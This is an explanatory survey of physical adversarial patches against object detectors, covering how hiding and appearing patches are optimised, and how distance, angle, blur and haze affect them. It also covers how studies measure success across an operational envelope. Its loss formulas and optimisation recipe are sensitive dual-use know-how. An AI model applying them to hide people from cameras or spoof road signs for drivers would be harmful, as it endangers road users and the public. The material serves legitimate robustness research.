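# Adversarial patches that keep working across distance and viewpoint

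## Object detectors and the patches made to fool them

An object detector is a neural network that takes in an image and returns a list of the objects in it, each with a rectangle around it, a class name such as "person" or "stop sign", and a confidence score. Driverless cars, surveillance cameras and robots use detectors to recognise what is in front of them. An adversarial patch is a fixed, printed pattern optimised to make a vision model err when the pattern is in view. A patch worn on the chest may stop a detector from reporting the wearer, and one on a poster may make it report a stop sign that is not there. Most patches work only at some distances and angles, partly because of how a camera records a flat object and partly because of how a detector turns pixels into boxes.

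### What a detector outputs

Many studies of patches use the YOLO family of detectors, which makes it a convenient example. *You Only Look Once* (2015) introduced the original design, in which a single network divides the image into a grid and predicts a few boxes and a set of class probabilities for each cell. *YOLOv3* (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) describes the third version, which gives each box four numbers for its position and size, an "objectness" score for whether it holds any object, and a score for each of 80 classes. The network starts from preset boxes, called anchors, and predicts how far to shift and stretch each one.

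For a square image 416 pixels wide, the detector's grids have 13, 26 and 52 cells a side. With three boxes per cell, *Daedalus* (2019) counts 10,647 candidate boxes. Nearly all of them contain no object, so the detector discards every box whose score falls below a preset confidence threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, lowering a box's score from 0.41 to 0.39 removes it from the output, so an attacker who wants an object to disappear need not drive its score to zero.

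Several boxes usually survive around the same object, and the detector has to decide which of them are duplicates. It does so with intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A box shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of 0.5 with its original position. In a step called non-maximum suppression, most detectors keep the highest-scoring box and delete others that have a high IoU with it. Researchers also use IoU to judge detectors, counting an object as found only if the predicted box's IoU with the true box reaches a chosen threshold, often 0.5. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Redmon and Farhadi cite a finding that people have trouble telling an IoU of 0.3 from one of 0.5 by eye.

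YOLO is a one-stage detector, so it predicts boxes and classes in a single pass. In a two-stage detector such as Faster R-CNN, one part of the network slides over the image and proposes regions that seem to contain an object, and another part classifies each region and adjusts its box. Transformer detectors use neither anchors nor proposals. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced DETR, which has a fixed number of output slots, many more than an image normally has objects, and predicts either an object or "no object" for each slot. Training matches every real object to exactly one slot, so the network learns not to produce duplicates and needs no step to delete them. When it came out, DETR did better than Faster R-CNN on large objects and worse on small ones. Researchers still group their test models into these three families. *Budget-Aware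 Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026), for example, uses one detector from each.

### Separate outputs for small and large objects

A convolutional network shrinks the image as it processes it. The deepest layers carry the most information about what an object is, but in a typical detector one cell there stands for a square of 32 by 32 input pixels, and a distant pedestrian may be narrower than that. Earlier layers keep the fine grid and carry less of the meaning. Lin, Dollár and colleagues (2016), in *Feature Pyramid Networks for Object Detection*, dealt with this by passing information from the deep layers back up to the finer grids and making predictions at every level. In their version of the two-stage detector, a region of width $w$ and height $h$ pixels goes to level

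$$k=\left\lfloor 4+\log_2\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{wh}}{224}\right)\right\rfloor$$

where a lower $k$ means a finer grid. A region 224 pixels square goes to level 4 and one of 112 pixels to level 3. A person twice as far from the camera appears about half as tall, so each doubling of the distance moves the same person one level down, as far as the levels go. The gain for small objects was large: in the proposal stage, average recall (the share of real objects that the proposals cover, averaged over several IoU thresholds) rose by 12.9 points for them, against 8.0 points for objects of all sizes.

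YOLOv3 has a similar design. Its three output grids are smaller than the image by factors of 32, 16 and 8, according to *Uncertainty Estimation in One-Stage Object Detection* (2019). Its nine anchors range from 10 by 13 pixels to 373 by 326. YOLOv3 reached an average precision of 18.3 on small objects, compared with 5.0 for YOLOv2, which has a single output grid, though other parts of the network had also changed.

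Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Seeing isn't Believing* that a detector that works at several scales reports an object as soon as any one of them detects it. A patch meant to create a false object therefore has to trigger only one scale, while a patch meant to hide an object has to suppress detection at every scale, and the scale that matters most changes as the object comes nearer.

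### From invisible noise to a printed pattern

Research on fooling neural networks began with changes too small for people to notice. In the formulation that Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) give in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, the attacker takes an image $x$ and a network $f$ and looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that

$$f(x+\delta)\neq f(x),\qquad \|\delta\|_p\leq\epsilon$$

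The second condition keeps the change small. In one common version, no pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$. Such a perturbation typically covers the whole image, and the attacker computes it for that image alone. It is of little use in the physical world, because an attacker cannot slightly change the brightness of the sky behind a stop sign.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, gave up on being invisible. They let the pattern take any colours at all but confined it to a small area, and they asked that it work in any scene. Their target was an image classifier, a network that gives one label to a whole picture. Write $A(p,x,l,t)$ for the image $x$ after someone has resized and rotated the patch $p$ by a transformation $t$ and pasted it in at location $l$. The patch they sought was

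$$\hat p=\arg\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\big[\log \Pr(\hat y\mid A(p,x,l,t))\big]$$

that is, the pattern that makes the wanted label $\hat y$ most probable on average over many images, positions, sizes and rotations. (Averaging over random viewing conditions goes by the name of expectation over transformation, or EOT.) In their best-known demonstration a classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, and "toaster" with 99% once they had laid a printed sticker next to the fruit. That is a single scene. For success rates they pasted patches digitally into 400 random images at each patch size, with a photograph of a real toaster as the control, and the photograph did much worse than the patches. They also held the printed patch up to a phone application whose model they had not optimised against. It had some effect there, but only when it filled a large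 part of the picture.

They expected adversarial patches to work less well against object detectors. A classifier has to pick one label, so a very conspicuous pattern can outweigh everything else in the image, whereas a detector judges each box separately. They thought a detector would label a toaster patch as a toaster and still detect the other objects in the picture.

### Hiding and appearing attacks

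An appearing attack makes the detector report an object that is not there, while a hiding attack stops it from reporting a real one. Researchers had already hidden stop signs, which all look alike. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) hid people, whose appearance varies, with a printed square about 40 centimetres wide held in front of the body.

To make a patch by optimisation one needs a number that says how badly the patch is doing, called a loss. For hiding, a simple choice is the highest objectness score left anywhere in the image. If $x_p$ is the image with the patch in it and $o_i$ the objectness of box $i$, then

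$$L_{\text{hide}}=\max_i\, o_i(x_p)$$

When the highest objectness score in an image is below the threshold, the detector reports nothing. Thys and colleagues compared patches that lower objectness with patches that lower the score for the class "person" and patches that lower the product of the two scores. They ran YOLOv2 at a threshold of 0.4 on a set of pedestrian photographs and measured recall, the share of people that the detector still found. Lowering objectness cut recall to 26.46%, lowering the product cut it to 39.31%, and lowering the class score alone cut it only to 77.58%. The class-score patches tended to make the detector classify the person as something else, and one patch came to look like a teddy bear to both the detector and the human eye.

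A square of random noise in the same place lowered recall to 87.14%, so about 13 of the 74 points lost come from covering the person with anything. Recall started at 100% by construction, because the same detector produced the reference boxes. The researchers tested the printed patch by filming people and judged the result by eye, without a count.

Many newer detectors have no objectness score, so *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2024) uses the highest class score for them instead.

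For an appearing attack the loss has to say where the false object should be and what it should be. Zhao and colleagues find the box $k$ that corresponds to the patch's position in the image and minimise

$$L_{\text{appear}}=1-o_k(x_p)+\beta\sum_j\big|c_{k,j}(x_p)-y_j\big|^2$$

Here $c_{k,j}$ is the score of class $j$ in that box, $y_j$ is the score that the attacker wants for it, and $\beta$ is a weight. The loss is small when the detector reports the chosen object in that box with high confidence. As the patch moves through the frame, $k$ changes, so the attacker has to recompute it for every image.

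### Changing the pattern while the network stays fixed

Gradient descent trains a network by computing how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, then moving every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Making a patch uses the same method but keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and changes the patch's pixels instead.

$$p\;\leftarrow\;p-\eta\,\nabla_p\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L\big(f_\theta(A(p,x_i,l_i,t_i))\big)$$

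The step size is $\eta$, and the average is over $n$ images, each with the patch pasted in. The patch starts as random noise and takes shape over many rounds. In each round, the program pastes the current pattern into a batch of photographs, runs the detector, and computes the loss. It then traces each patch pixel's influence on the loss back through the network and the pasting step, and adjusts the pixels. This requires every operation to have a usable slope, but the decision to keep or discard a detection at the threshold has none. Bayer and colleagues therefore take the highest score before the detector removes duplicates, and even before it squeezes its raw outputs into the range from 0 to 1.

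The image behind the patch differs from one example to the next, so a patch can lower the average loss only if it works against many backgrounds. It must also work at many sizes and angles if the sampled transformations include them.

### White-box and transfer attacks

The update above requires the detector's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker optimises the patch on the model under test. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises it on one model and tries it on another, hoping both respond to the same patterns. The patch of Thys and colleagues did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, and later transfer results vary a good deal.

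Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, tested patches made on one pedestrian detector against others and recorded the attack success rate (ASR), the share of images in which the attack achieves its goal. Patches transferred best within a detector family, and one made on YOLOv5 reached 87.05% on YOLOv2. Patches made on a transformer detector fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time, while patches made on YOLO models fooled the transformer detector 16.19% to 61.90% of the time. Against Faster R-CNN, patches made on YOLO models reached only 3.81% to 29.90%. However, another comparison in the same paper lists 79.24% for a patch made on YOLOv2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, which is hard to reconcile with that range. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) also reports successful transfer between YOLO models and Faster R-CNN, in both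 directions.

The transformer result does not hold as a rule either. Bayer and colleagues tried 280 patches on 28 real-time detectors and measured the fall in detection accuracy. Patches made on RT-DETR, a transformer model, were among those that transferred worst. Patches made on larger models usually transferred better than those made on smaller models of the same family. A detector's age alone does not seem to determine how vulnerable it is. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports that its patches stayed effective on RT-DETR2, YOLOv8 and YOLO11, none of which was among its main test models. Transfer probably depends at least as much on the particular pair of models and the method used to make the patch as on the model family.

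Any such figure also needs a control, since an object of the same size covers the same part of the target whatever its pattern. For this reason, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026) compares every model's result with a size-matched control.

### One pattern, many images

An attacker who alters digital images can compute a new perturbation for every frame, whereas a printed patch cannot change, though it can be reused on different objects. Zhao and colleagues describe a car driving towards a stop sign that carries such a patch. As the car approaches, the camera records the pattern at different sizes, in different shapes and under different reflections. The detector receives only these images, and may process an image in a different output from the one it used a second earlier. The question is whether the attacker can find a single pattern $p$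 whose images, near and far, frontal and oblique, all push the detector's scores the same way.

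## How distance and viewing angle change what the detector sees

When a camera moves away from a patch, or off to one side, the patch covers fewer pixels in the picture. Blur, haze and the camera's processing change the colours of those pixels, and the detector usually shrinks the whole picture before analysing it. Simple geometry gives the size of some of these effects, but others depend on the weather, the camera and the detector.

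### How many pixels the patch covers

Engineers often express a camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of $f$ pixels, an object one metre wide that faces the camera from one metre away appears $f$ pixels wide. Let $W$ be the width of a patch, $d$ its distance, and $\theta$ the angle between the direction it faces and the direction of the camera. As long as the patch is small compared with its distance, the width of its image footprint (the pixels it covers) is about

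$$w=\frac{f\,W\cos\theta}{d}$$

A patch 50 cm wide, seen by a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, appears 125 pixels wide at 4 m and 12.5 pixels wide at 40 m. Its height shrinks in the same proportion, so a square patch covers about 15,600 pixels at 4 m and about 156 at 40 m.

The cosine accounts for foreshortening, the narrowing of a flat surface viewed from the side. The patch loses 3% of its apparent width at 15 degrees, 29% at 45 degrees and half at 60 degrees, which leaves 62.5 pixels at 4 m and 6.25 at 40 m. Its height stays the same, so a sideways view also squeezes the pattern in one direction. Optimising a patch only for frontal views does not account for this distortion.

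Moving a camera changes several things at once, but changing its focal length from a fixed position isolates the effect of the footprint. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) did this with a virtual camera in three-dimensional models of real scenes. Zooming out lowered the ASR. Zooming in raised it until the gain levelled off or the frame began to cut off the object's surroundings. Rolling the camera about its own axis, which leaves the footprint almost unchanged, had less effect. The number of pixels therefore seems to matter separately from any effect of the air or the viewing direction.

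Yuan and Zhang also stuck printed patches on seven real objects, including road signs, a laptop and a book, and took about 300 photographs of each. They targeted an image classifier, and the attack succeeded if the classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen. From less than a metre away, the attack succeeded in 62.57% of photographs taken within 15 degrees of head-on, 30.22% of those between 15 and 45 degrees, and only 0.19% of those beyond 45 degrees. The patch's loss of apparent width alone would suggest a smaller drop. Between 1 and 3 metres, however, photographs from beyond 45 degrees had the highest success rate of all, 66.89%. The figures pool different objects, so one easy target photographed mostly from the side could produce this result. Even so, the results suggest that the cosine of the viewing angle is not a reliable predictor of attack success.

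### Detail lost to sampling and blur

Each pixel records one colour, the average of the light that falls on it. A camera needs at least two pixels to show a dark stripe next to a light one, so a patch $w$ pixels wide can show at most $w/2$ pairs of stripes. For the 50 cm patch, that is 62 pairs at 4 m and 6 at 40 m. These limits assume that the stripes line up with the pixels. If the stripes are shifted by half a pixel, every pixel averages half a dark stripe and half a light one, and the pattern becomes a uniform grey.

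Stripes too fine for the pixel grid either average out or produce moiré, broad bands that are not on the patch. Cheng, Hu and colleagues explain in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World* (2024) that cameras commonly have a filter in front of the sensor that blurs the light slightly to prevent moiré. The blur stays the same size on the sensor while the patch's image shrinks with distance, so it affects distant patches more. A blur two pixels wide is 1.6% of the patch's width at 4 m and 16% at 40 m.

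As distance increases, a pattern loses its high spatial frequencies (fine texture) first and its low ones (coarse shapes) last. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) describe this loss as a mixing of neighbouring colours and point out that oblique views and digital resizing also cause it.

One of their digital tests gives a rough idea of how much detail a patch needs. They built patches out of single-colour regions and varied the number of regions from 500 to 4,000. Against YOLOv2, patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions had little effect. The effect rose sharply at around 1,000 regions and did not increase with more. A square patch of 1,000 equal regions has about 32 along each side, so it must be at least 32 pixels wide to give each region one pixel. The 50 cm patch in the example is that wide out to about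 16 m. This is not a hard limit, because a pattern optimised for distant views may work with fewer, larger shapes.

### Haze, colour shift and sharpening

Air scatters some of the patch's light away from the camera and scatters skylight towards it, which is why distant hills look pale and blue. If $I_0$ is a colour as it appears close up and $S$ is the colour of the skylight, Cheng and colleagues give the colour at distance $d$ as

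$$I_d=I_0\,e^{-\beta d}+S\,\big(1-e^{-\beta d}\big)$$

where $\beta$ is larger in hazier air. The contrast between any two colours on the patch shrinks by the factor $e^{-\beta d}$. If $\beta$ were 0.005 per metre, for example, 82% of the contrast would remain at 40 m. Unlike blur, haze weakens coarse shapes and fine texture equally.

After taking a picture, a digital camera typically adjusts it to look better, for example by raising the contrast or saturation. It may also sharpen the picture, which distorts a small patch more than a large one. In the version that Cheng and colleagues describe, the camera multiplies each pixel's value by five, subtracts the values of its four neighbours, and then smooths the result. Where an area of brightness 0.4 meets one of brightness 0.6, the pixels on the dark side of the boundary drop to 0.2 and those on the bright side rise to 0.8 before the smoothing.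 These darker and lighter bands hardly matter on a patch 125 pixels wide with large shapes, but on a patch 12 pixels wide, nearly every pixel may lie next to a boundary, so sharpening changes most of the pattern.

Cheng and colleagues estimated how much each of these effects contributes. They photographed printed images at seven distances from 4 to 40 m and fitted a simulation of the air and the camera to the photographs. The full simulation differed from the real photographs by an average of 0.11 on their error measure. The error rose to 0.12 when they left out the camera's adjustments, to 0.13 when they also left out the blur, and to 0.14 when they left out the haze as well, so no single effect dominates. However, these figures only measure how closely the images match, and a small error in an image could affect a detector greatly or not at all.

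### The detector's resizing and its separate outputs

Detectors usually work on images of a fixed size. If a camera frame is 1,920 pixels wide and the detector shrinks it to 640, every footprint loses two thirds of its width. The table gives the results for the 50 cm patch, with stripe pairs rounded down.

| Distance and angle | Width in the camera's frame | Stripe pairs at most | Width after resizing | Stripe pairs at most |
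|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m, head-on | 125 pixels | 62 | 41.7 pixels | 20 |
| 4 m, 60 degrees | 62.5 pixels | 31 | 20.8 pixels | 10 |
| 40 m, head-on | 12.5 pixels | 6 | 4.2 pixels | 2 |
| 40 m, 60 degrees | 6.25 pixels | 3 | 2.1 pixels | 1 |

By the rough 32-pixel estimate above, resizing reduces the limit for the 50 cm patch from about 16 m to about 5 m. A camera with twice the resolution and the same field of view would not change the resized figures, because its focal length in pixels would double but the detector would shrink the frame by a factor of six instead of three.

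Distance also changes which part of the detector detects a person. A person 1.7 m tall is 142 pixels tall in the resized frame at 4 m and 14 pixels tall at 40 m. A detector with size-specific outputs, such as YOLOv3, uses different outputs to detect the person at these two distances. A pattern that suppresses the output for large objects may have no effect on the output for small ones.

This last cause is inferred from how detectors work. The usual distance tests cannot confirm it, because moving the camera away or zooming out also removes detail from the patch. Digitally enlarging photographs of distant patches could separate the two effects, because it would return the person to the detector's output for large objects without restoring the lost detail.

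### The dispute over stop signs in 2017

In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued that distance and angle were reason enough not to worry about attacks on driverless cars. A moving car photographs a stop sign from many positions, they reasoned, and a pattern that fools the detector from one position fails from most others. The car can take a majority vote over its recent frames, so a few errors will not make it miss the sign. The argument also assumes that attackers cannot make one pattern that works from most positions, which Lu and colleagues treated as an open question. They wrote that if nobody could make such a pattern, adversarial examples might turn out to be a curiosity.

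The researchers supported the premise about position with an experiment. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of the pictures to the sign, and computed three altered versions of each crop meant to make YOLO detect nothing. The first method (fast sign) changes each pixel by a fixed amount in a single large step, the second (iterative) takes many smaller steps, and the third (L-BFGS) searches for a small change that still works. Each alteration covered the whole sign and was computed for a single picture, without averaging over views. The researchers printed everything on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. Apparent width depends on actual width divided by distance, so an A4 sheet at 1.5 m appears as wide as a 30-inch stop sign at about 5.4 m.

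Their measure was the destruction rate, the share of adversarial images that stop being adversarial once someone has printed and photographed them. Write $C(X)=1$ if the network recognises the sign in image $X$ and 0 if it does not, $X_{\text{adv}}$ for the altered version, and $T$ for printing and photographing. Then

$$d=\frac{\sum_k C(X^k)\,\big(1-C(X^k_{\text{adv}})\big)\,C\big(T(X^k_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\sum_k C(X^k)\,\big(1-C(X^k_{\text{adv}})\big)}$$

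They made another 30 sets of prints to attack a road-sign classifier. They tested all the prints on YOLO, so for these 30 sets the test amounts to a transfer attack.

| Patterns made against | Method | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO detector | Fast sign | 78% | 82% |
| YOLO detector | Iterative | 32% | 86% |
| YOLO detector | L-BFGS | 51% | 93% |
| Sign classifier | Fast sign | 70% | 22% |
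| Sign classifier | Iterative | 60% | 67% |
| Sign classifier | L-BFGS | 90% | 100% |

The results for the iterative patterns are the strongest evidence for the premise. Two thirds of these patterns still worked when printed and photographed from 0.5 m, so printing alone did not ruin them, but most failed from 1.5 m. Fast-sign patterns made against the classifier worked better from 1.5 m than from 0.5 m. Lu and colleagues attributed this to the patterns' coarser texture, which agrees with the account of sampling above. They concluded that a pattern works best at a particular distance, which is not necessarily the nearest.

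These rates are based on few prints. YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints at 0.5 m and only 28% at 1.5 m, so distance made signs hard to detect with or without an attack. The published percentages match a calculation that counts only the prints whose unaltered version YOLO detected at the same distance, which would be 65 and 28 of the 100 signs. By the same reasoning, the rates for the patterns made against the classifier would be based on 20 prints at 0.5 m and 9 at 1.5 m, so the reversal in the fast-sign row would be based on only nine prints.

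Lu and colleagues also attached poster-sized signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen, running YOLO on two frames a second. YOLO rarely got the altered signs wrong. In one run, it labelled a sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others. In a small test of viewing angle from about 20 cm away, it labelled an altered sign a toilet from one direction and recognised it from the rest. The group admitted that their attack may have been weak because it tried to change everything YOLO predicts, including box positions, when it only needed to lower the score for stop signs.

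Meanwhile, Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had put posters and stickers on stop signs and fooled classifiers from a range of distances and angles. The Illinois group replied with a second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017). They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the pictures and videos from Evtimov's team. Both detectors found every altered sign in the published pictures, and in the videos they found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives no detection rates, and Lu and colleagues considered the result too clear to need a significance test.

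They offered several reasons why a detector should be harder to fool than a classifier. Evtimov and colleagues had cropped each picture closely to the sign and resized it before classifying it, which undoes most of the effect of distance and slant. Their classifiers worked on images of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas each YOLO prediction draws on at least 64 by 64, so an attacker has more pixels to overcome. A detector's boxes are also never quite accurate, so the pattern appears in a slightly different place within the box each time and has to work in every position. A detector can also use the sign's surroundings, which a close crop removes.

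Lu and colleagues also raised a more theoretical doubt. If one pattern keeps fooling a network as the distance and two viewing angles vary over a range, the network must be wrong about a whole three-dimensional family of images, and it is not obvious why its errors would be so orderly. One possible explanation is that the network learned from objects seen from many sides, but the group found no proof of this. They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

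### Which premises held up

A later study, *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), supports the premise that an unprepared pattern fails. It compares the effect of patches generated on digital images before and after printing. YOLOv3 detected objects with an average confidence of 0.96 without a patch. A digitally inserted patch lowered this to 0.55, but a printed one lowered it only to 0.88, so the printed patch lost about four fifths of the effect. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 0.98, 0.77 and 0.93.

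One pattern can work over many views. Cheng and colleagues optimised a single pattern on simulated views from 4 to 40 m, and included their model of the air and the camera in the optimisation. They printed the pattern on a 72 by 50 cm sheet, which volunteers held in front of themselves at seven distances from 3.5 to 41 m. The attack success rate (ASR), which they defined as the share of people that YOLOv5 failed to find, averaged 74% over the seven distances, compared with 5% for a sheet of random coloured blocks.

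This was a modern detector that places its own boxes and can use the full surroundings, so the reasons in the second Illinois paper show at most that detectors are harder to attack. The result also shows that orderly families of errors exist, at least across distances, but it doesn't explain them. If a pattern succeeds in most frames, majority voting loses much of its value. This point about voting is an extrapolation, since Cheng and colleagues tested pedestrians at fixed distances, not road signs from an approaching car.

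The second Illinois paper is also weaker evidence than its title suggests. Lu and colleagues showed YOLO and Faster R-CNN the signs that Evtimov and colleagues had optimised against two small classifiers, and found that the patterns did not transfer. That result is little evidence about patterns made for a detector from the start.

### How the effect fades in later tests

Optimising a patch to work at a distance does not guarantee that it will. In *DOEPatch*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2023) blurred the patch more heavily on people who appeared smaller during optimisation, and simulated rotation, changes of light and folds in the cloth. They then printed 30 cm patches on T-shirts and photographed wearers indoors and outdoors, taking 100 images per patch in each range of distances. The best patch's attack on YOLOv2 succeeded in 53% of images at 2 to 4 m. All the patches did worse at 5 to 7 m,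 and none had any effect at 8 to 10 m.

Tan and colleagues attribute the decline to the smaller and blurrier image of the patch, but a 30 cm patch is not especially small at 9 m. Through the same lens, the sheet that Cheng and colleagues used would look about half as large at 38 m, and at that distance YOLOv5 missed 73% of the people holding it, compared with 2% of those without it. The comparison is loose because the cameras and detectors differed, but it suggests that the T-shirt patches lost their usable pattern while their images still had enough pixels for a patch to work.

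At 2 m, the best patch on the same T-shirts succeeded in 70% of images taken from directly in front. The rate fell as the wearer turned, then recovered towards 180 degrees because the shirts also had a patch on the back. From the side, much of the drop occurred because the curve of the body hid the patch, which the cosine for a flat surface does not account for.

Recent measurements show the same decline with distance. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports a test with a printed patch and a current phone camera. The detector's average precision (a score that falls with missed and false detections) recovered from 60% to 85% as the distance grew from 0 to 9 m. In Yuan and Zhang's nearly head-on photographs, the ASR stayed at about 60% out to 3 m and was 24.70% beyond that. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*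 describes a test, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle, in which the patch worked best at 1 to 1.5 m rather than at the shortest distance measured.

A patch's effect seldom declines smoothly with distance or angle. Bagley and colleagues took unusual care to keep other conditions constant. They placed life-sized cardboard figures in a laboratory with controlled lighting and displayed the patches on a screen, so they could swap patterns without moving anything. The patches generally weakened as the distance increased from 2 to 9 m, but with large spikes that did not follow the trend. The researchers also expected the attack to be strongest head-on and to weaken evenly out to 45 degrees on either side. The results followed this pattern only roughly, and some patches still worked at the extreme angles. The researchers suspect that losses in the camera and the room's lighting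 play a part.

Distance can seem to help the attacker, because the person shrinks along with the patch and becomes harder to detect. Huang and colleagues filmed someone with their patch walking from 5 m to 30 m away. They counted a failure when the prediction was wrong, its confidence was 0.5 or less, or its box had an IoU of 0.5 or less with the true box. The YOLO models failed over most of the range. Faster R-CNN and a transformer detector were fairly reliable close up and failed more often at medium and long distances. In poor light, the detectors lost 2 to 5 m of their stable range even without a patch.

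The patch makes little difference when the person is far enough away. When Cheng and colleagues extended their test to 50 m, YOLOv5 missed every person who held the adversarial pattern, but it also missed 98% of those who held nothing.

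## Measuring where a patch works

YOLOv5 misses almost everyone at 50 m even without a patch, so any patch looks successful at that distance. To measure a patch's effect, researchers have to count the detector's failures with and without it, and separate the results by distance and angle. They also have to decide what counts as a failure, because that decision alone can halve the success rate for one set of adversarial clothing.

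### Success rate, attack gain and operational envelope

Yuan and Zhang calculate the attack success rate (ASR) separately for each bin, a group of images with similar viewing conditions, such as all photographs from 1 to 3 m away and within 15 degrees of head-on. For a bin $\mathcal B$,

$$\mathrm{ASR}(\mathcal B)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal B|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal B}s(x)$$

where $s(x)$ is 1 if the attack succeeds in image $x$ and 0 if it fails. Other studies use the same fraction but count different things. Cheng and colleagues count people, and treat a person as found only if the detector returns a box with a confidence and an IoU of at least 0.5. Zhao and colleagues count video frames.

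The share of frames in which a patch works doesn't measure whether those frames are consecutive. A detector that misses a sign in half the frames may miss it intermittently or for several seconds at a stretch, which is more dangerous for a car. Zhao and colleagues therefore also report the highest success rate over 100 consecutive frames, about 3.3 seconds of video, from more than 10 m away. Outdoors, their hiding patches, excluding one restricted to red, fooled YOLOv3 in over 50% of all frames and over 93% of the best 100-frame run.

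Attack gain is the ASR with the patch minus the failure rate without it under the same viewing conditions:

$$\mathrm{AG}(\mathcal B)=\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{patch}}(\mathcal B)-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{no patch}}(\mathcal B)$$

Yuan and Zhang use it for hiding attacks and for attacks that aim for any wrong label from a classifier, because both can appear to succeed just because the view is difficult. For attacks that aim for one particular wrong label, they report the plain ASR.

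The operational envelope is the set of viewing conditions in which a fixed patch succeeds. Yuan and Zhang describe a viewing condition $\theta$ with nine numbers: three for the direction in which the camera points, three for its position relative to the object (including distance), and three for its zoom and the sideways and vertical shift of the image. If $\Theta$ is the set of all conditions under study and $S(\theta)$ is 1 where the attack succeeds, the envelope is

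$$\mathcal E=\{\theta\in\Theta\mid S(\theta)=1\}$$

Researchers can't test every condition, so they sample some and report a rate for each bin. If attack success rate (ASR) defines the envelope of conditions where a patch works, the envelope can include conditions where the detector would have failed without the patch. Attack gain is a safer basis for the envelope because it accounts for those failures.

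### One pattern from 5 to 50 metres

After their main test, Cheng and colleagues tested their printed sheet at eight more distances. They also tested people holding a sheet of random coloured blocks and people holding nothing. The table shows the share of people YOLOv5 missed and the attack gain, which is calculated from the miss rates for the adversarial pattern and for no sheet.

| Distance | Adversarial pattern | Random blocks | No sheet | Attack gain |
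|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 39% | 0% | 0% | 39 points |
| 9 m | 41% | 0% | 0% | 41 points |
| 15 m | 98% | 0% | 0% | 98 points |
| 21 m | 93% | 0% | 0% | 93 points |
| 28 m | 97% | 15% | 0% | 97 points |
| 38 m | 73% | 1% | 2% | 71 points |
| 45 m | 65% | 20% | 29% | 36 points |
| 50 m | 100% | 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| Average | 76% | 17% | 16% | 60 points |

ASR is highest at 50 m, at 100%, but the attack gain is lowest there. At 5 m, ASR is only 39%, the lowest of any distance, but the sheet accounts for all of it because the detector found everyone without the sheet. Subtracting the averages gives a gain of 60 points, which corrects for the detector's own failures but is not close to the gain at any single distance. A camera above a shop door, filming people at 5 to 9 m, would miss about 40% of those holding the sheet, while a street camera filming at 15 to 28 m would miss about 96%.

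The average also depends on which distances the researchers chose. Without the 50 m test, the average gain would be 68 points. Using gain instead of ASR also shortens the envelope. It runs from 15 to 50 m if the ASR must be at least 50%, but ends at 38 m if the gain must be at least 50 points.

A small gain does not prove that a patch is weak. At 50 m the gain could not have exceeded 2 points, because the detector found only 2% of people to begin with. Dividing the gain by the share of people found without the patch gets round this ceiling:

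$$h=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{patch}}-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{no patch}}}{1-\mathrm{ASR}_{\text{no patch}}}$$

This is the share of otherwise detected people that the patch hides, assuming the detector would still miss everyone it missed without the patch. It is 51% at 45 m and 100% at 50 m, but the 50 m figure probably rests on one or two photographs, since the main test used only about 30 images per distance in each of three trials. The 50 m test therefore gives almost no information about the patch. Cheng and colleagues ended their main test at 41 m because most of the detectors they tried found fewer than 60% of people beyond that distance, even without an adversarial pattern.

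The two controls also show roughly how noisy these figures are. Random blocks should not fool a detector, yet at 28 m YOLOv5 missed 15% of the people holding them and none of the people who were empty-handed. At 45 m it detected people holding the blocks more often than empty-handed people. Differences of 10 or 15 points at a single distance may therefore be due to chance.

### Why hiding can get easier with distance

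Zhao and colleagues found that distance affected hiding and appearing attacks in opposite ways. For the hiding attack, they stuck patches on a real stop sign, covering 20% to 25% of its area. For the appearing attack, they used a 60 cm square poster designed to make YOLOv3 detect it as a stop sign. They filmed both with phones at distances from 5 to 25 m and at angles of 0, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, on a cloudy day and a sunny day.

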